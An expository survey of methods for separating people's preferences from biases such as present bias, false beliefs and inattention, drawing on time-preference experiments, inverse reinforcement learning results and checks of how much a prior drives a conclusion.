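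Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, measured the curvature of utility without relying on lotteries. They had 494 people in Nairobi divide money between an earlier and a later date. Each shilling postponed grew to between 1.1 and 4 shillings. Someone whose utility was proportional to money would put everything on one date, but participants split the money in about 60% of decisions. The paper estimates curvature from how they adjusted the split as the return changed, and present bias by comparing decisions where the earlier date was today with similar ones where it was two or four weeks away. Each person made 48 decisions, enough to estimate individual preferences.

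All payments went to participants' phones. When same-day money arrived as people left the session, the estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924. When it arrived at the end of the working day, people discounted later payments by less than 1% relative to it. A few hours' wait nearly removed the bias, which suggests that "now" can be very short for money. An experiment that sends its earliest payment in the evening could therefore miss the bias.

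Borrowing and saving outside the laboratory could still distort the results, since someone with access to cheap credit should respond to interest rates instead of her own impatience. She would put all the money on the later date whenever the experiment paid a better return than the bank. Most participants with substantial savings did not do this, even at returns above 100% over four weeks. The researchers also found no link between estimated time preferences and shortage of cash. This evidence favours true discounting of money, but we can infer little from it about how much someone values a doughnut or a gym visit.

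### The same sums without a delay

People's choices about money may look hyperbolic because delayed sums are hard to evaluate. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the delay. They asked people to value amounts such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid the result immediately. An exponential discounter with a monthly δ of 0.96 would do the same calculation, but here it has a right answer. $50 is worth $30.64 after 12 shrinkings and $1.62 after 84.

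Participants valued the money too low after a few shrinkings and far too high after many, which is the pattern of hyperbolic discounting. In the task with real delays, participants' apparent yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the matched task, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional shrinkings, or 86% as much. The researchers fitted the β-δ model to the matched task and recovered the correct δ of 0.96, but estimated β to be 0.85. An analyst who assumed that participants made no mistakes would have reported present bias, even though the matched task involved no waiting.

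In decisions about real delays, when participants were sure of their answers and gave the same answer twice, impatience fell only 10% as much as in other decisions. Participants' discounting became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems. Noisy foresight in its usual form cannot explain the results of the matched task, because that task involves no future experience.

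The 86% does not mean that mistakes cause 86% of hyperbolic discounting in general. Two tasks can produce similar curves for partly different reasons, and the correlation between people's answers in the two tasks was 0.34, so answers in one account for only about 12% of the variation in the other. A woman who smells doughnuts at the counter also doesn't have to multiply 0.96 by itself twelve times, so errors in that calculation can't explain her choice. In addition, the delayed payments in this comparison were hypothetical, while the immediate ones were real.

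By this test, reversals are better evidence of present bias than the shape of the discount curve. When Enke and colleagues moved both payment dates back by four to six months, apparent yearly impatience fell by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias predicts. The same change raised it by 3.8 points in the matched task, so calculation errors worked against the reversal instead of producing it. The researchers recommend testing for present bias over money by moving both dates, although this method showed a much smaller effect than they had estimated from the curve.

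### Bed nets and other repeated decisions

Field data can separate bias from preference if they record more than one stage of a decision. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied a health programme in rural Orissa, India, that provided insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets protect people from malaria but need fresh insecticide from time to time. A household that skips the treatment may dislike the trouble, think malaria unlikely or give too little weight to the future.

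Purchase records alone would not separate these explanations. Mahajan and colleagues combined households' decisions about buying and re-treating nets with information on their expectations. Their model also requires exclusion restrictions like those in the booking example, and it allows for unknown proportions of unbiased, sophisticated and naive households.

Under these conditions, unlimited data would determine the share of each type and the exact preferences of unbiased and sophisticated households. The data would determine only a set of possible preferences for naive and partly sophisticated households, who mispredict their own later choices.

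Mahajan and colleagues estimate that just over two-thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent, and that both sophisticated and naive households were considerably present-biased. They put the cost of the resulting underinvestment at about five times the price of a net. These estimates are reliable only if the exclusion restrictions hold.

Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, look for this kind of variation in people's options. Suppose a café gives away a regular's table after two missed lunches in a row. One woman ate there yesterday and can skip today without losing her table, but another skipped yesterday and would lose hers if she skipped again. If today's lunch is worth the same to both, the difference in how often they go shows how much they care about future lunches.

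The café's rule has to depend on at least two past days, because if a single missed lunch were enough to lose the table, skipping today would have the same consequence for both women. With a long enough history, Schiraldi and Levy can identify an exponential discounter's δ and utilities without setting the utility of any action to zero in every state. To separate β from δ, they need more variation, such as a commitment that takes effect only after a delay. They argue that the usual field experiment, which offers one commitment on one occasion, does not provide enough variation.

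### The same person in different environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can recover an agent's utilities from its behavior in two sufficiently different environments. Their proof also works with one environment and two different discount factors. It covers exponential discounters who follow the softmax rule, and assumes that their tastes stay the same and that the observer knows both discount factors and where actions lead.

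With α = 1, the probability of each action satisfies

ln P(a | s) = U(s, a) + δ · E[L(s′) | s, a] − L(s)

where L is the long-run value of a state. In one environment, an observer can pick any values for L and find utilities that fit. If the same agent also chooses under another discount factor, subtracting one equation from the other removes U:

ln P₁(a | s) − ln P₂(a | s) = δ₁ · E[L₁(s′) | s, a] − L₁(s) − δ₂ · E[L₂(s′) | s, a] + L₂(s)

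With ten states and three actions, this gives thirty equations for twenty unknown values. If the actions lead to different enough states, the equations determine L₁ and L₂ up to a constant, and the utilities can then be calculated. A person's discount factor may be hard to change, but adding a known chance that the activity will end after each step has much the same effect as lowering it.

A similar change helps distinguish the two gym members who each exercised 27% of the time when k was 1 per step. One lost 16 units of utility by exercising and gained 30 a step later, while the other lost 1.5 and gained 1. If both join a gym where the benefits take two steps to arrive, exercise is worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the first woman, who almost never does it, and −1.5 + 1/3 = −1.17 to the second, who still does it 24% of the time. The woman who wants to be fit gives up because the later benefits, her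 main reason to exercise, now count for less.

If the observer does not know k, these choices about exercise have another possible explanation. A woman with k = 0.5 who suffers 21 units from exercising and gains 30 would value exercising at −1 in the original gym and −6 in the new one, just like the woman with k = 1. To tell the two women apart, the observer would need to see another choice, such as how often each joins. Any of these comparisons can also mislead the observer if the person has not noticed that the new gym works differently, because a false belief then looks like an unusual taste.

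### The observations compared

| Observation | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Near and distant choices made on one day | Uneven discounting from stable tastes with exponential discounting | Distrust of later payments, shortage of cash, slips |
| The same choice made in advance and on the day | People who keep to their plans from people who revise them | New information, changed tastes, shortage of cash, slips |
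| Prices in later money, in advance and on the day | Ordinary surprises from a systematic change of mind | Present bias or false beliefs about the day |
| Paying for a commitment | Sophisticated present bias from stable tastes and from noisy foresight | Mistaken acceptance; refusal fits both naive people and unbiased ones |
| Desired, expected and actual behaviour | Sophisticated from partly naive people | Other reasons for wrong forecasts |
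| Lotteries, or money split between dates | Discounting from the declining value of extra money | Whether attitudes to risk carry over to delay; outside borrowing and saving |
| Matched tasks without delay | Errors of calculation from attitudes to time | How far the errors extend to goods other than money |
| Purchases and later upkeep, with expectations | Shares of unbiased, sophisticated and naive people | Exact preferences of naive people; whether the exclusion restrictions hold |
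| Options that depend on several past choices | Discounting from utility | Whether past choices also change tastes; β and δ without further variation |
| Several environments with known discounting | Different utilities that produce the same behaviour in one environment | Unknown discounting, unstable tastes, false beliefs about the new environment |

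## Simplicity and learned bias models in place of hand-chosen priors

Observing an agent in two environments reveals its preferences only if the observer already knows how it plans. In the restaurant study, Evans and colleagues did not know how the agent planned, so they listed a few possible biases and chose a prior for each, though someone else might have listed different ones. Researchers have tried to avoid choosing biases and priors by hand, either by favouring the simplest explanation that fits or by learning the bias from data.

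### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simplicity cannot replace assumptions about how people plan. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The reward is the value she places on each action in each state. The planner turns a reward into a policy π, which specifies what she would do in every state. The planner includes her biases, false beliefs and limited foresight.

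Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy π, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer has to find the planner p and reward R that produced the policy, with p(R) = π. But every possible reward fits with some planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no set of preferences. They add a result by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows only the policy. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

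A woman heads for the café from a distance but stops for a doughnut when she reaches the counter. At least five pairs of bias and preference produce this behaviour.

| | How she plans | What she wants | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Discounts naively, with k = 1 | Doughnut 10, café meal 15 | Help her get past the doughnuts |
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
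| Indifferent | Does the same things whatever she wants | Nothing | Nothing would help or harm her |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |
| Negated | Discounts naively, with k = 1, and picks the lowest value | Doughnut −10, café meal −15 | Keep her away from both, above all the café |

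The last pair works because it makes the values negative and has the woman pick the lowest one, and these two reversals cancel. From a distance, the doughnut is worth −3.33 and the café meal −3.75, so she heads for the café. At the counter, the doughnut is worth −10 and the café meal −7.5, so she takes the doughnut.

Each pair gives her behaviour a probability of one, so observing it never changes the prior odds between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, their relative probability makes no practical difference, since either can be used to make predictions. But a helper who wants to serve the woman's preferences needs to know which pair is right.

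### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, can often choose between theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply one to the other. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
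2. The fully rational, indifferent and perverse pairs need only the program for the policy and a few more instructions, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions, so the negated pair is about as simple as the intended one.
4. The intended pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs that fit.

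If all four hold, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the intended one, and barely distinguishes the intended one from its opposite. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that everyone always makes the best possible decision.

The results about degenerate and negated pairs hold for any programming language that can express the necessary operations briefly. Some such restriction is needed, because a contrived language could encode the intended pair as a single 0. Changing the measure of complexity does not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair just as simple, and the other two also stay simple if the planner can read the reward's source code. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour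 the interpretation in which the woman wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's would favour the one in which she is fully rational.

The claim that the intended pair is more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that any serious account of human bias has to be very detailed. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of bias has to specify the strength of the effect in each case.

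They also argue that the policy does not contain this detail. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational. Even one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. A split into planner and reward therefore includes information about whoever made the split. Finally, people have tried to understand human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

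### Whether simplicity might be enough after all

Critics can accept the results about degenerate pairs and still reject the conjecture. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so a program for any of them has to generate the policy. Perhaps the shortest way to generate it is to run the woman's real preferences through her real planning process. The intended pair would then be the simplest, and the program for each degenerate pair would be the program for the intended pair with a few extra instructions.

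On this view, the informal arguments show only that the intended pair is complex, when they need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. It also doesn't matter that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks, since any particular way of producing a policy does. Critics add that the same argument would undermine physics, where we can also split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways. For example, a law could ignore the initial conditions and list every event. Yet most scientists trust simplicity to find the real laws.

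Defenders answer that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, which is like finding the policy. Unlimited data and computing power would therefore give physicists what they want, but someone looking for preferences would still have to split the policy into bias and preference. Defenders also point out that the intended pair determines how far each of a person's actions falls short of her interests. The pair could be as simple as the policy only if there were a short way to calculate all these shortfalls from the policy, and nobody has found one. Critics reply that this assumes the answer, because a short calculation would exist if the intended pair were the shortest way to generate the policy, but neither side has a proof.

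The dispute matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program. If the intended pair is 20 bits longer than each of the three degenerate pairs, its probability is about one in three million. If the critics are right and the intended pair is the shortest of the five in the table, its probability is 89% when each of the other four needs 5 extra bits, and 50% when each needs only 2.

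Even on the critics' view, simplicity favours the intended pair by only a modest factor over explanations that would badly mislead a helper, and more observations would not increase that factor. Simplicity could also favour the negation of the intended pair in a language whose basic search operation finds the smallest value instead of the largest. The critics themselves doubt that the shortest program for a human being would divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

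### What normative assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need the normative assumptions described in the discussion of the restaurant study. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior on how people plan. A normative assumption supplies part of that prior, or part of the prior on rewards.

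If we assume that people usually do fairly well by their own standards, the perverse and negated pairs become improbable for the woman at the doughnut counter. If we also assume that what people want affects what they do, the indifferent pair becomes less likely. We could exclude the fully rational pair by assuming that people care more about lunches than about individual footsteps. But other pairs nearly as strange would remain, such as one in which she is fully rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. Excluding these one at a time would eventually amount to writing down the intended pair by hand.

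Some normative assumptions let the observer use evidence other than behaviour. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

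If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. That would suggest she wants the money. If she estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she probably wants him to win. To draw either conclusion, we have to assume that the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behaviour.

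They also give a reason to think that usable assumptions exist. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, although neither behaviour nor simplicity determines these judgements, so people must share further assumptions that researchers could try to describe.

### A neural network that learns how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried to use very few such assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the whole planning process instead of specifying a bias. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy.

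They used a value iteration network, which is based on a standard method for finding the best route. That method gives every square on a map a value, then repeatedly updates it using the square's reward and the best value the agent can reach from there. The network has the same structure, but training can change how it combines the values of neighbouring squares, so it can learn to plan badly in systematic ways, for example by misjudging how often a step will go wrong. Because the network is differentiable, the researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would affect the predicted actions. They can then adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

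They assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, since someone who always minimises the opposite of her reward also plans in the same way everywhere. They therefore tested two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then freeze it and infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
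- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of a perfect planner. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies of the person, with no rewards known.

The "people" were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of agent, including an optimal one for comparison. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated, and another planned only a short way ahead. The overconfident and underconfident types misjudged the chance that a move would go as intended. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule.

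The researchers scored each method by giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring the true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two result columns in the table come from networks trained to imitate an optimal or a noisily optimal agent, without learning any bias from the data.

| Simulated agent | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily optimal | Some rewards known | Close to optimal | Neither assumption |
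|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 2.6 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Without either of the further assumptions, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, as expected from the impossibility result.

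Yet the version with neither assumption was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, it correctly predicted the naive agent's next action 71.1% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the version with known rewards and 61.8% for the version that assumed near-optimality. The planner and rewards it learned worked well together, but the rewards were no use to a different planner. Predicting behaviour well, even in new surroundings, is therefore poor evidence that a method has correctly separated preferences from biases.

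Knowing the rewards improved the average by only three points over assuming near-optimality. In a podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Shah said he had expected a much larger advantage. But the effect varied widely by type of agent. For noisy agents with hyperbolic discounting, knowing the rewards added more than 20 points, while the method that assumed near-optimality did about as well as one that assumed noise. For overconfident agents, knowing the rewards made the results worse. So in these simulations, assuming near-optimality was a weak substitute for knowing the rewards when the agent was both noisy and time-inconsistent, as many real people are.

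The scoring is also lenient. Shah told Filan that success depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A method could do that and still misjudge how much the agent valued everything else, which a helper would need to know when the agent's wants conflict.

The network also introduces errors. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumes optimality, they recovered 98.1% of the reward for the optimal agent and 96.1% for the naive one. The network that had learned the naive agent's bias from known rewards recovered only 91.1% for that agent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. This holds for the agents without noise, but for the noisy naive agent, the exact planner's score fell to 47.7%, about half of what the network achieved with known rewards. An exact planner that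 allowed for noise might have done better, but the comparison does not include one.

The method also relies on priors. Shah explained to Filan that using one network for all tasks acts as a preference for simple planners, since neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Starting from an optimal planner acts as a prior in favour of optimality. Filan pointed out that the strength of this second prior depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. Researchers who choose different training settings could therefore make different assumptions about human rationality without writing them down as probabilities.

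### What a known goal adds

Known rewards help because they remove one of the unknowns. In the doughnut example, the woman's choices showed only that her discounted value for the café meal was 8, so V = 8(1 + k). Suppose she also plays a game in which the observer knows the later prize is worth 12 to her. If she treats the prize as equivalent to 8 now, k must be 0.5. The observer can then infer from her lunch choices that the café meal is worth 12 to her, more than the doughnut's 10.

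The second step assumes that she discounts lunches as she discounts prizes. If her k for lunches is only 0.1, the café meal is worth 8.8 and she prefers the doughnut. Her choices in the game and at lunch would be the same either way, so the observer could not detect the mistake from them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and call their assumption of a shared planner very strong.

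It can also be hard to know a person's reward. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. According to expected utility theory, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. This would avoid having to estimate how much less each extra dollar is worth to a person, though it relies on people weighing probabilities correctly. The researcher must also assume that participants care only about the tickets and not, for example, about finishing early.

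### Learning what people believe about their actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use known goals to study false beliefs. A driver who skids on an icy road may have wanted to go straight and misjudged how the car would respond. The researchers call a person's beliefs about the effects of her actions her internal dynamics, T. She chooses by the softmax rule, and she values an action at

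Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where she calculates the average using T instead of the true probabilities. V is the value of the next state s′, and γ is an ordinary discount factor. If the observer knows R and γ, only T is left to fit. Having learned T, the observer can use it to infer unknown rewards in other tasks.

One known goal is usually not enough to work out what someone believes. If we only see her heading for one target, we could explain everything she does by supposing she believes every action leads straight to it. With several targets, the beliefs we attribute to her have to explain why she takes different actions in the same place. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps the estimated beliefs close to reality by allowing her to expect only results that some real action could produce. In simulations, the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew,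 and the prior also improved them when the simulated person's beliefs were similar to the truth.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether they could infer rewards from a simulated person with false beliefs. A standard method failed when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the beliefs learned from known goals. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, though much worse than learning the beliefs first. The researchers link its weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They add that their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct beliefs would then usually be too difficult.

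They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as known goals. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that took each command, inferred what effect the player expected, and carried out the command whose real effect came closest.

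With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could tell that players were making systematic errors, but their model assumed from the start that those errors came from the players' beliefs.

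### Attention as a source of bias

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have paid attention to the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model the second possibility. Their driver selects a set C of objects to think about, such as nearby cars and traffic cones, and plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of selecting a set is

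P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) )

V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan would really turn out. The driver loses one unit for each object in C, because attending to an object takes effort. The bias H makes the driver more or less likely to notice particular kinds of object, whether or not they matter for the plan.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid world, with randomly chosen biases towards or against noticing ice, cones and parked cars. They recovered the biases for ice and cones well. The bias for parked cars was harder to estimate because hitting one lost the driver 100 points, which gave drivers a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias. In a more realistic test, the researchers used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They recovered three attention biases for 215 simulated drivers, using about 12 minutes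 of driving from each.

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the rewards and inferred only the biases. They left inferring both at once, and testing on human drivers, to future work. The results therefore show that an observer can estimate a driver's inattention when the driver's goals are known. Reddy and colleagues showed much the same for false beliefs.

A further experiment tested more directly whether a preference can reproduce behaviour caused by a bias. The researchers took 100 journeys by a driver who tended to overlook ice and tried to explain them by a liking for ice. They adjusted the strength of that liking, the amount of noise and the discount factor to fit the journeys as closely as possible. The fitted driver still behaved differently. The original driver crossed two particular ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and sometimes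 failed to reach the goal.

Here the observed behaviour counts against one explanation based on preference but not all of them, because the researchers allowed only a bonus for driving on certain ice patches. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some sufficiently elaborate reward would reproduce the journeys exactly. The experiment favours inattention if we also assume that drivers have fairly simple tastes.

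### Priors from populations and language models

Shah and colleagues suggest another way to use data: learn a prior over planners from many tasks and apply it to new ones. If those tasks came from many people, the prior would describe how biases vary across a population. But like the prior built from a thousand diners' choices, it would need known goals or other independent evidence.

Language models offer a different source of normative assumptions. They learn from a large amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may absorb many of the assumptions that people share. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimate how likely the agent's actions would be under each. The full version of the method then calculates the posterior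 using Bayes' rule, while another version has the language model estimate the posterior itself.

The researchers compared these versions with simpler ways of prompting a language model and with an exact Bayesian observer. The hypotheses concern preferences, so choosing well among them does not show that a language model can weigh a preference against a bias. Testing this would require agents whose preferences and biases the researchers already know.

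Abels and colleagues come closer to such a test, although their subjects are language models, not people. Their model allows for discounting, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and occasional choices unrelated to the agent's values. Some of these biases overlap. For example, an agent that always plans one step ahead behaves exactly like one that gives the future no weight.

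They also estimated the players' preferences from 15 standard tests that economists and psychologists use to measure such things as concern for others or for the environment. The preferences measured in the tests did not consistently predict what the players did in the games. Some preferences may appear only when motives conflict, and an observer who took a prior from the tests and attributed the remaining behaviour to bias could mistake these preferences for errors in planning.

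## Testing whether the prior set the answer

A prior learned from a population or a language model can decide between bias and preference just as a hand-chosen one can. Five steps show how far it did so in any reported result:

1. Compare the prior with the posterior, both for the conclusion and for each parameter behind it.
2. Change the bounds, the scale and the prior on noise, and recalculate.
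3. Plot how well the model can fit the choices at each level of discounting.
4. Simulate agents of each kind and check whether the method can tell them apart.
5. Report the lowest and highest probabilities that any admissible prior would give.

In the doughnut example, the woman took a doughnut worth 10 at 73% of lunches, which implies that the discounted value of the café meal was 8. With a uniform prior on k from 0 to 1, the observer was 81% confident that she preferred the café.

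### Comparing and changing the prior

The observer's probability rose from 50% to 81% after the lunches, but this rise may depend mostly on the prior. The standard deviation of k fell only from 0.29 to 0.28, whereas it would shrink towards zero if the lunches identified k. A posterior that matches its prior is a warning that the prior may have set the answer, but even a posterior that differs from its prior may depend mostly on it.

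In the second step, changing the upper limit on k can change the 81% probability to anywhere from 0% to 89%. The assumed noise also affects the result. If α were 1 instead of 0.5, the same lunches would imply a discounted value of 9 and a 92% probability that she prefers the café. If α were 0.25, the discounted value would be 6 and the probability 41%.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) offers a more systematic check. The analyst raises the prior to a power close to 1, which strengthens or weakens it slightly, and does the same to the likelihood, which imitates having more or fewer observations. A result that changes with the prior but not with the likelihood depends on the prior. For example, if k has an exponential prior with a mean of 1 and V can be as high as 200, the probability that she prefers the café is 88%. Squaring the prior on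 k, a larger change than the method uses, lowers this to 71%. Squaring the likelihood instead leaves it at 88%, because the lunches have already fixed the discounted value.

This check fails for uniform priors. A constant raised to any power is still a constant, so the check would find no sensitivity in the original doughnut calculation or the restaurant study. The paper warns that finding no sensitivity does not prove there is none. With uniform priors, the analyst has to change the prior's bounds by hand.

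When an analysis compares whole explanations, *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) recommends reporting results for a range of prior probabilities, along with the smallest prior probability that would give a firm conclusion. For the woman's single reversal, the Bayes factor for discounting over slips was 7.0 when V could reach 20. To be 95% sure of discounting, an observer would need a prior probability for it of at least 73%. When V could reach 200, the Bayes factor was 0.70 and the required prior rose to 96%. Readers can then judge whether their own prior would have been that high.

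### Plotting the fit along the trade-off

In the third step, the analyst fixes k at each value in turn, finds the V that best fits the choices, and records the log-likelihood. Suppose the woman takes the doughnut at 730 of 1,000 lunches. The best log-likelihood is −583.3 at every k from 0 to 1, so any peak in the posterior for k comes from the prior.

The same plot shows which new observations would help. The table gives the woman's choices at three points on the flat line when the doughnut is two steps away and the café is three. The last column gives the average loss of log-likelihood, relative to the truth, after 100 of these distant choices if her true k is 0.5.

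| k | V | Takes the doughnut at the counter | Chooses the café from a distance | Loss after 100 distant choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 73% | 27% | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 73% | 48% | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 73% | 58% | 2.3 |

A hundred distant choices nearly rule out k = 0, the value at which she would prefer the doughnut. They are only weak evidence against k = 1, so it would take longer to learn how large her bias is than to learn that she has one.

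### Simulating agents with known preferences

Researchers who study choices over time already test their methods on simulated agents. For each model and experiment, *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* draws 100 combinations of parameters from posteriors estimated for real participants and simulates the experiment 100 times with each combination. The researchers then fit the model to these 10,000 sets of responses and compare the estimates with the parameters used in the simulations.

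A similar test shows how much evidence a method's choice between two explanations provides. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* compares a perceptual model with a value model of how anxious people generalise. The researchers simulated 120 data sets from each model, and their method correctly identified 104 of the value data sets and 101 of the perceptual ones. At most 19 perceptual data sets were misidentified as value data sets, so a result favouring the value model multiplies the odds of that model over the perceptual one by at least 104/19, or about 5.5.

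For the doughnut lunches, we can simulate one woman with k = 0 and V = 8, who prefers the doughnut, and another with k = 0.5 and V = 12, who prefers the café. Both take the doughnut 73% of the time, so after enough lunches the observer is 81% confident that each prefers the café. The method therefore infers the wrong preference for every woman like the first.

A test that draws the simulated women from the observer's own prior would miss this failure. Among those with a discounted value of 8, 81% would indeed prefer the café, so the method would look perfectly calibrated. The analyst should instead simulate agents across the whole trade-off, including those who are rare under the prior. Some agents should also violate the model's assumptions, as in Heidhues and Strack's example of an unbiased agent whose payoffs are uniform but are analysed as if they were normal.

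### Bounds over every admissible prior

Trying priors one at a time can miss the one that would change the conclusion. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, calculate the whole range of conclusions at once. They divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data cannot, then keep a single prior for the first and allow every possible prior for the second. For the doughnut lunches, the first part is the prior on the discounted value c, and the second is the prior on k for a given c.

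Let D be the set of parameter values for which a claim is true, and let IS(c) be the identified set for a given c. The lowest and highest posterior probabilities of the claim are

lower = P( IS(c) lies entirely inside D | data )

upper = P( IS(c) overlaps D | data )

To make the claim as improbable as possible, we put all the weight on points in the identified set where it is false. We can't do this for values of c where the claim is true at every point in the set, so only those values count towards the lower probability. For the upper probability, we put all the weight on points where the claim is true, so every value of c with at least one such point counts.

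With c = 8 and k between 0 and 1, V lies between 8 and 16. The woman prefers the café if V is above 10, which is true in only part of that range, so the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1. The 81% is one of many answers in between, and the lunches give no reason to choose it over the others.

The bounds can also fall between these extremes. Suppose a short record of lunches gives c a normal posterior with mean 9 and standard deviation 1. V then ranges from c to 2c. The whole range is above 10 when c is above 10, which has a probability of 16%. Part of it is above 10 when c is above 5, which is practically certain. The probability that she prefers the café is therefore at least 16%, whatever the prior on k between 0 and 1.

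The bounds depend on which values of k the analyst treats as admissible. If the analyst allows only values up to 0.2, both bounds are 0, so they don't protect against a badly chosen limit.

Now suppose that the woman makes no random errors and the observer sees her reverse her preference. She chooses the café from a distance and the doughnut at the counter, so

10(1 + 3k)/(1 + 2k) < V < 10(1 + k)

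The left side is always at least 10, so she prefers the café at every point that fits, and both bounds are 1. The distant choice alone establishes this, because she chose the café even though it was further away. The choice at the counter shows only that k is above zero, so the probability that k exceeds 0.5 can still be anything from 0 to 1.

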